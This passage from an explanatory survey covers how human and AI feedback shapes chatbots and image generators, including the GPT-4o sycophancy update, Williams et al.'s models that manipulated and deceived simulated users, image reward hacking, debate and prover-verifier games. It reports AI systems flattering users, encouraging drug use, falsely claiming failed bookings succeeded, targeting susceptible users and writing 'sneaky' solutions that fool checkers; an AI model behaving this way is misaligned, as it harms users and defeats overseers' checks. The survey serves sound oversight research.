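The comparison also has to be between probabilities. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, evaluators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model that reproduced this rate exactly would add ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to the score of an answer with jargon. If two answers differed only in jargon, the one with jargon would then score higher every time. Counting which answer scores higher, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can therefore make an accurate model look extreme.

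The extreme result does occur in the policy, though. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores higher, so a 54% preference among people can become a habit in the trained system, even if the reward model has learned their choices perfectly. The penalty for drifting from the starting point limits this effect, but some exaggeration comes from the training itself rather than from the evaluators or the reward model.

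Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' part of the problem by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though it rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not favored more than people did before the change.

### Ratings from the person being served

Arena visitors compare two answers and have little at stake. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot's user may want comfort, agreement or help with a decision, and can rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user knows best whether the answer was pleasant, but other people may recognize bad advice before the user does.

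On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

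OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. The total favours the candid answer if the ratings have a weight below 0.5 and the flattering one if the weight is above 0.5, so a small change in the weight can cause an abrupt change in behaviour.

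Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the model because of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is strong evidence that a process guided by users' approval can produce a model that its developer considers harmful, but weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up data in particular. This is because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for a version without the new reward. The trial with users would have favoured an agreeable model even if the thumbs-up data had played no part in training.

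Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about half a year before the update. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned harmful ways to earn good ratings, such as encouraging some therapy users' destructive habits, including drug use, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

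The models also learned to recognise and target users who responded well to manipulation, even when these were only 2% of the simulated users, while behaving properly with everyone else. Suppose a manipulative answer raises the rating by 1 point among the 2% and lowers it by 1 point among the others. Using it on everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, but using it only on the 2% would raise the average by 0.02. This targeting would barely show in an average rating or a test with typical users.

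Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers had a language model play the susceptible users, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are or how they would behave.

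The therapy and booking cases show different weaknesses in user ratings. The user who hears that a bad habit is fine has understood the answer and liked it. The user with the false booking would not have liked the outcome, but gave the rating before finding out. If users gave ratings later, they could account for the missing booking, but someone who still enjoyed being agreed with might not change their mind.

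Salience probably matters less for a thumbs-up than for a panel of pictures, because the user is already reading the answer and has no rival answer to compare it with. It may still affect whether users rate an answer at all. Most people don't rate most answers, and an unusually charming or annoying one may prompt a click when a sound but unremarkable one would not. Developers could check this by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing them with the ratings that users volunteer.

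## Image generators trained on what people find attractive

Arena also ranks image generators by blind vote, with each visitor choosing between two pictures made from their written prompt. Developers use millions of such choices to train new generators. A generator trained on pooled votes learns a single standard and applies it to everyone's pictures, whereas Picbreeder's users each followed their own interests.

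### From votes to pictures

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe what they call the first general-purpose reward model for pictures made from text. They took prompts from real users, with four to nine pictures for each. Trained annotators rated every picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked each prompt's pictures from best to worst. In two months, they produced 136,892 comparison pairs. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry rule to fit a reward model that scores a picture together with its prompt. Annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs, and the finished model agreed with them about as often.

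Developers then train the generator to make pictures that score higher. Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps. During training, they stopped at a random point in the last ten, predicted the finished picture and calculated how to change the generator's weights to raise the picture's score. Other developers use reinforcement learning, as in chatbot training.

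A high score from a reward model doesn't guarantee that people will like a picture. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest used the reward model ImageReward to train the same generator in five ways on 1.5 million prompts. Xu and colleagues' method had the highest average score, 1.29, against 0.85 for Zhang's version of reinforcement learning. But human raters ranked its pictures fourth of the five and those from Zhang's method first. Some of the high-scoring pictures were overloaded with detail and fine noise. Since people disliked the result, the fault lay in the reward model and the training, not in people's taste.

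Zhang and colleagues also found that training on ImageReward alone made the mix of skin tones across many generated people less even. On a scale where 0 means equal shares of four categories and 0.87 means that everyone falls into one, the generator went from 0.57 to 0.66. Adding rewards for varied skin tones and for including the requested objects brought it down to 0.50 and kept most of the gain in ImageReward's score. An evaluator who compares two portraits of a judge can't see that nearly all the generator's judges have light skin, so votes on pairs provide no direct way to correct this.

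### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people think a picture is better made when the face in it is more attractive. They analysed answers from 47 people, who each ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants were asked to rank the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own aesthetic preference. Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive they found each face, from 0 to 100.

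The main test compared only the two photographs in each set, which couldn't contain generator errors. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

Favouring attractive faces is a reasonable response when researchers ask people to rank images by aesthetic preference, but it looks like a mistake when they ask about fidelity. Liking a face seems to have misled people about the quality of the picture, much as the halo effect leads people to assume that attractive strangers are kind or intelligent.

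The experiment can't fully separate the two qualities, though. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings. Good lighting can also improve both a photograph and the look of the person in it. The researchers did check that none of the photographs was labeled "blurry" in the source collection.

To see how much this could affect a ranking, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate one, treating the photographs and the generated faces as two competing systems. They picked one face of each kind from every set. One simulation used the more attractive generated face and the less attractive photograph, and the other did the reverse.

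| Selection | Average attractiveness, photographs | Average attractiveness, generated faces | Generated faces' lead, fidelity wording | Generated faces' lead, aesthetic wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attractive generated faces | 34.1 | 67.9 | 117 points | 131 points |
| More attractive photographs | 63.5 | 53.7 | 3 points | −24 points |

Across both wordings, the attractive generated faces led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Changing the wording made a difference of only 14 points.

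These figures probably overstate the effect of attractiveness alone, because someone who picks the most attractive generated face will also tend to avoid faces with crooked eyes or smeared teeth. The two selections are also unequal, with a gap in attractiveness of 34 points in one and 10 in the other. Mannering and colleagues say the simulation shows a possible weakness of rankings, and they don't claim to measure the distortion in any existing ranking.

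### The same preference in reward models

The researchers next looked for the bias in reward models. They used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 features, one at a time, in 100 photographs, which produced 16,000 pictures. The features included pale skin, a pointed nose and overall attractiveness. In four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score or tied for the strongest. The correlations were 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions and was the starting point for several of these reward models, showed no such pattern. This suggests the bias came from training on preferences.

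Editing a face to look more attractive may also change its skin texture or the quality of the picture. The researchers therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections. This correlation is weaker than in the edited pictures, but the editing program can't have caused it.

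The fifth model, ImageReward, had a correlation of only 0.30, and three other features mattered more. Its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity and the match to the prompt, while the people whose choices trained PickScore were told to "Click the image you personally prefer". This difference fits the effect of wording in the human experiment, but the two models also differ in data and design, so wording may not be the whole explanation.

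Optimising a picture for such a score can override the user's request. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate classifier rated the resulting faces 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score, and the faces' average attractiveness rating rose to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score is also supposed to be higher for pictures that match the prompt, but it rose as the match got worse.

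In a smaller test with 300 faces, the optimisation changed 61 from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to another classifier. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger.

The researchers removed much of the bias from the scores by subtracting the part that attractiveness predicted. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction leaves the original votes unchanged, and it relies on a program that learned to rate attractiveness from the tastes of its own annotators.

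### Do people always choose the vivid picture?

Training on human choice can also push image generators towards bright colours. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPS, an earlier reward model in the HPSv3 family. Its pictures became more colourful until they looked over-saturated and unrealistic.

Different reward models can also lead a generator to opposite styles. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found this in inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. A generator filled each gap in 16 ways, a reward model picked the best and worst results, and the generator trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization. Training with HPSv2 as the judge led to bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dim light, muted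 colours and simple compositions.

Both reward models were trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices, and they predicted new choices about equally well. On 500 pairs judged by volunteers, HPSv2 matched the volunteers' choices 82% of the time and PickScore 80%. The two models could still disagree with each other on as many as 38% of pairs (18% + 20%), if they never made the same mistake. Using one of them to pick the best and worst of 16 candidates then consistently pushes the generator toward that model's biases.

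Which judge was better depended on the generator. The table shows GPT-4's average scores, out of 100, on one of the study's two benchmarks. GPT-4's judgments agreed with the volunteers' 86% of the time.

| Generator | Before training | Trained with HPSv2 | Trained with PickScore | Trained with the average ranking of all the reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
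| FLUX.1 Fill | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant, and it gained more from PickScore, which prefers muted ones. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer pictures and gained more from HPSv2. People may like a moderate amount of colour and detail, in which case a reward model that always favours more, or always less, will eventually push a generator past that amount. Averaging the reward models' rankings worked well for both generators, probably because opposite biases partly cancelled out. It wouldn't help with attractive faces, because HPSv2.1 and PickScore both favour them.

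Shen and colleagues judged the differences in colour and light from example pictures and did not measure them. They also did not show volunteers pairs that differed only in brightness, so the biases may come from the people who supplied the choices or from how the reward models learned from those choices. Even so, the study is good evidence that training on human choices doesn't always make pictures more vivid.

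### Missing objects and extra limbs

A developer may reasonably want pictures with a popular look, and a user who gives no instructions about colour has little reason to call the colours wrong. But if the user asks for two dogs and the picture shows one, the picture is verifiably wrong.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked such facts for 310 long prompts from arena users. A language model broke each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions, and another model answered them from the picture. If an object was missing, questions about its colour or position also counted as failures. The best of 11 systems satisfied 85.5% of the requirements and the worst 52.3%.

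Recraft V4 was 29th in the arena at the time but came fourth in this test. HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th in the arena and came tenth. The researchers conclude that a high arena rank does not predict whether a system follows prompts, but this overstates their result. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.64 across the 11 systems, so the votes contain some information about missing objects. The prompts averaged about 430 words, and a voter comparing two pictures is unlikely to check 30 details, so some voters may have overlooked missing objects rather than decided that they didn't matter.

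Training can make image generators leave out more of what a prompt asks for. After training on HPSv3 alone, a generator scored 33% higher on HPSv3 but about 14% lower on following prompts. Training on the checklist alone raised the prompt-following score by 8% but did not improve either of two preference scores.

Other errors are visible without reading the prompt. Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These errors appeared with every reward they tried, including an object-detector reward unrelated to people's preferences, so human taste can't be the only cause.

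They also collected 202 pairs in which people had judged one picture sound and the other faulty. HPS scored the sound picture higher in only 108 pairs, barely more than half, and ImageReward did so in 133. These results don't show whether the original evaluators had overlooked such faults or the reward models had failed to learn from their choices.

### Five million votes and a checklist

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tried to keep the benefit of votes while checking the facts separately. They trained a reward model on about 5 million arena votes, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they randomly varied each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added faint noise, to make the scores less sensitive to such details. They didn't test the reward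 model without the filtering or the colour changes, so the contribution of each is unknown. A 5% change would also do little to disguise a very vivid picture.

They then trained a generator, FLUX.2-dev, on the preference score and two checklists. One checklist, with about 18 questions per prompt, covers what the user requested. The other covers unwanted additions, such as scenery behind an object that should have no background. It applies only to the roughly 31% of prompts that a language model classified as strict. "Cat in red moccasins", for example, isn't strict, because it leaves the generator free to invent a setting. They rescaled each of the three scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them with equal weight.

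After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs when the user had asked for a drawing or another style. For a second version, they added detectors for both faults. If a detector finds a fault, the preference score z becomes

min(z, 0).

The researchers cut above-average scores to 0 and left below-average ones unchanged, so the generator gets no extra reward for satisfying the detectors. Finally, they averaged the weights of the versions trained with and without detectors.

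The table shows how often a Gemini model preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original generator's across 1,000 prompts. The researchers also repeated the training using PickScore instead of their own reward model.

| Training reward | With the arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
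| The same, plus unwanted content on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus unwanted content on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The previous row, plus fault detectors | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Preference alone brought no overall improvement, even when it was based on 5 million votes. Adding the checklist for requested content made the largest difference, 8 to 12 percentage points. The benefit of checking for unwanted content is less certain. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, there was almost no gain with the arena reward model (55.7% to 56.1%) but a clear one with PickScore (53.7% to 61.1%). The margins of error are about ±2.5 points, and each result comes from a single training run.

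The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, though the version trained with them won more often for clean text and closer adherence to the prompt. When the researchers gave a bonus to pictures that passed the detectors, instead of cutting the scores of those that failed, the win rate with the arena reward model fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

The number of votes mattered too, but less than the checklists. With both checklists and a reward model trained on only about 10,000 votes, the generator won 53.7% of comparisons, at least as high a share as with millions of votes and no checklists. With the checklists and all the votes, it won 64.2%.

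Ideogram 4 was a stronger generator to begin with, so training could do more damage. After training on the arena reward model's scores and a check of the lettering in its images, it won only 26.6% of comparisons with its original version. Adding both checklists raised this to 55.3%.

People also voted on the new versions in the arena. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 points, enough to win about 60% of votes against the original, and Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224. The voters had no checklist, so their approval suggests that a model can follow prompts and still be popular. But the researchers didn't enter a version trained on preference alone, so the evidence for what each part contributed comes from AI judges.

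All the researchers are affiliated with Arena, and their system both learned from arena votes and was ranked by them. A bias that voters share would therefore help its ranking. The checklists offer limited protection against such a bias because their questions come from the prompt. They could detect an attractive face when the user had asked for a plain one, but if the prompt doesn't mention looks, the preference score can still favour the attractive face.

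## Giving evaluators more time, better views or later evidence

Arena's researchers filtered out careless voters and added checklists, but each voter still compared two pictures and picked one. Other researchers have given people more time to judge, told them what happened afterwards, or supplied an AI assistant to help them find faults. Some of these changes helped, some did nothing, and a few made people's judgments worse.

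### Twenty minutes of research

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only three minutes for each question, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people much longer to check an AI's answers. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants made their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always. Half also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

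Participants answered 74% of the questions correctly without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have done as well. Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true claims, and people who verify those may take them as support for the conclusion.

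Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that seeing the answer first did harm, but the result is a reason to test having evaluators research the question before they see the output.

When evaluators have a deadline, the designer also has to decide what happens to unfinished work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a court case met each of several requirements, and the website marked as satisfied any requirement they had not finished reviewing. In chatbot training, a rule like this would reward outputs that take a long time to check.

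### Judging after the consequences

Extra time doesn't help if the evidence doesn't exist yet, as with the false bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulations. In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead collect the rating after the outcome.

In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one or leaves. The shopper rates the chatbot only after a second language model simulates what happens next, such as the television turning out not to have 8K resolution. Training uses these later ratings the way RLHF uses immediate ones.

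Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who played shoppers in ten scenarios. Utility in the table is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
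|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so no number of immediate ratings would have shown which gave better advice. The test is good evidence that the later ratings produced a more honest chatbot. However, a language model supplied all the training ratings, and people took part only in the test.

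Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcome do limited damage because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. To test this, they replaced the simulator with a much smaller, less accurate model. Average utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings.

Random errors in the simulator do less harm than systematic ones, though. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome at random 20% of the time, suitable products appear suitable 80% of the time and unsuitable ones 20%, so training still favours good advice, but less strongly. If the simulator always overestimates the battery life of one brand, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand. The argument also requires keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because the simulator might otherwise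 treat the chatbot's claims as true.

The outcome also has to arrive soon enough. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much the comparison between two systems can change because of consequences that come after the rating. If the evaluator sees N steps into the future, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a step ranges from r_min to r_max, the limit is

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

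With γ at 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation that covers only the first week after a purchase provides no evidence about a fault that appears in the second year.

The later ratings did little to reduce sycophancy. After the shopping training, Liang and colleagues scored how much the chatbot's answers changed to suit a user's stated preferences, and the score fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

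### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can look for faults that people miss, but it can also mislead them. In 2024, OpenAI built a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in other models' work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an assistant's output are useful. Their assistant checks whether a sentence written by Gemini is accurate. It searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. From 1,918 sentences, they used the 280 on which its confidence was lowest. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people, each received different parts of the output or no help. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences, while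 the majority vote of people working without it was right on 71.3%.

Showing people search results and quotations worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and when the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but lowered it significantly when the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants had read several warnings that the assistant could be mistaken.

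People were also needed for only the hardest 15% of sentences. When the assistant decided the cases it was sure about and a majority of people with the quotations decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Designers would therefore have to keep testing an assistant as their evaluators improve.

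### Hearing both sides

Another way to keep an AI assistant from misleading people is debate, in which a second model defends a different answer and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. In earlier studies, including experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. It helped less reliably in other settings.

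*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. They decided whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either two debaters or a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser stayed about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

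With a single adviser, people could easily be talked out of a correct belief. When a judge was right and the adviser argued the opposite, the judge switched in about half of 140 sessions. When the judge was wrong and the adviser right, the judge switched 75% of the time, so true arguments had only a modest advantage.

The comparison flatters debate because a real assistant would normally be right more than half the time. Combining Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% with a wrong one. If these rates held, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would give

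0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%,

which matches debate. Judges might trust such an adviser more, so this is only a rough estimate.

Recchia and colleagues made the more realistic comparison in another experiment, in which 192 people questioned an AI that was right on three out of four questions. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This half got 73% of the final answers right, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the AI alone, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong. They also made people less easily swayed by the AI, as the odds people gave its answer rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. Reading both sides may therefore be most useful where mistakes are rare but serious.

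*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent study, with 507 participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. It covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser.

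The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its improvement may be a return to chance. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 92 people and the other about 80. With groups that small, the final difference of 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8, so it could be luck. The evidence that debate helped people is stronger than the evidence that it helped more than a single adviser did.

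Carro and colleagues also combined several people's judgments after they had read a debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debates. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence predicted accuracy here, unlike in the research experiment. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total.

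Debate is slow: Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged 11 minutes. At that rate, the 700 comparisons for one of Christiano and colleagues' robots would take about 128 hours instead of less than one. A designer could have people judge a small sample by debate and leave the rest to AI judges, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results when AI models judged debates. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

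None of these experiments trained a system on the judgments people made with help. Training could produce debaters that exploit the judge, as happened in a study with AI judges cited by Carro and colleagues. Another study with AI judges, by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate reduced gaming compared with ordinary training. The advantage may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

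### Answers written to be checked

Designers can also train the system to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school maths problems and rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its solutions became more accurate but also longer and stranger, and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

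Kirchner and colleagues' alternative uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover receives one of two instructions for each problem, either to be "helpful" and write a correct solution or to be "sneaky" and write a wrong one that looks right. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The prover's reward is

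- s, if s is above 0 and the solution is right or wrong as instructed
- −s, if s is above 0 and the solution is not as instructed
- −1, if s is 0 or less.

After each round, a new verifier learns from the solutions from every round so far, including the sneaky ones. This resembles the version of Reynolds's camouflage game in which the hunters learn. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

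The solutions were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because the model had to do its reasoning and its explaining in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, which leaves the solver's accuracy intact. The paper leaves testing with people to future work.

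The method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot study, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study's design may have been flawed. The method needs the sneaky instruction because a prover trained only to convince the verifier might become more convincing without becoming easier to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained without assigned roles, a similar pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy.

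Training for legibility requires problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on school maths. It worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. In law or medicine, designers would have to find out again which verifiers are a good substitute for people.

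### Crediting what the evaluator thought they saw

Designers could also leave the evaluator's mistake uncorrected and account for it when interpreting the feedback. If someone praises a hovering robot hand because they believe it is grasping the ball, the praise is evidence that they value grasping. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré work out when a designer can infer what the evaluator wants this way.

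They assume that people judge behaviour by a limited set of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Let R(f) be how much the evaluator values feature f. The true value of an attempt and the evaluator's feedback are then

true value = Σ (how strongly f is present) × R(f)

feedback = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes f is present) × R(f).

The values R(f) are the same in both sums. A designer who can work them out from the feedback can calculate the true value of every attempt, including those the evaluator misunderstood.

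In the earlier example of the hand, the feedback revealed only that 0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8, where g is the value of a grasp and h the value of a hover. Now suppose there is a second, blurry camera. The evaluator gives apparent grasps in its clips a 30% chance of being real and scores them 0.3, so

0.3g + 0.7h = 0.3.

Only g = 1 and h = 0 satisfy both equations. The evaluator was unsure what had happened in both views, but their doubts differed enough to reveal their values. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the true value of any attempt. This is guaranteed when the features of every possible attempt can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator infers from the different observations.

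The designer has to know which features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each one is present in every attempt, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present in every observation. Mistakes about these beliefs cause errors in the inferred values. For example, if the designer put the evaluator's belief for the second camera at 10% instead of 30%, the equations would give hovering a value of about 0.23 instead of 0. The main theory also assumes that feedback comes as exact scores, though an appendix extends it to choices.

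Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify all this by hand. They show that an approximate model is enough if it is complete and can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already include the features people care about. They have not tested the proposal, and it needs an AI model that can detect whether the hand held the ball, or whether a proof is correct, when the evaluator could not.

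### Why no single change is enough

None of these experiments measured salience. They mostly gave people one answer to check or two to compare, whereas people choosing from fifteen pictures may never look properly at some of them. Later evidence wouldn't correct this, because a shopper who picks the most eye-catching product and finds that it works learns nothing about a better one they ignored. Showing every option for the same length of time would address the problem more directly, as style control does for rankings, but neither method would expose a false claim.

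When a fault is hidden from evaluators, they need more information. The white depth lines gave the robot's evaluators a better view, and restoring the full story gave Chandna and colleagues' reward model something to check quotations against. But Kenton and colleagues' AI judge could read every solution in full and still accepted wrong ones, because it lacked the ability to spot the errors. Debate can supply that ability only if one side recognises the fault and can explain it. It would not settle whether the robot hand was grasping the ball if both debaters had watched only the same video, because neither would know.

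Persuasion can also keep working after people see the outcome if it changes the standard they use to judge that outcome. A chatbot might convince a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that they don't need it, and the shopper would then be satisfied with a television that lacks it. Hearing an opposing argument before the purchase might help, but it wouldn't reveal that the television breaks after a year.

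Combining the changes would cover more of these failures, but each comparison would take longer. Evaluators would have to read two arguments, a set of quotations and a report on the outcome every time, and when they get tired they may go back to choosing whatever stands out.
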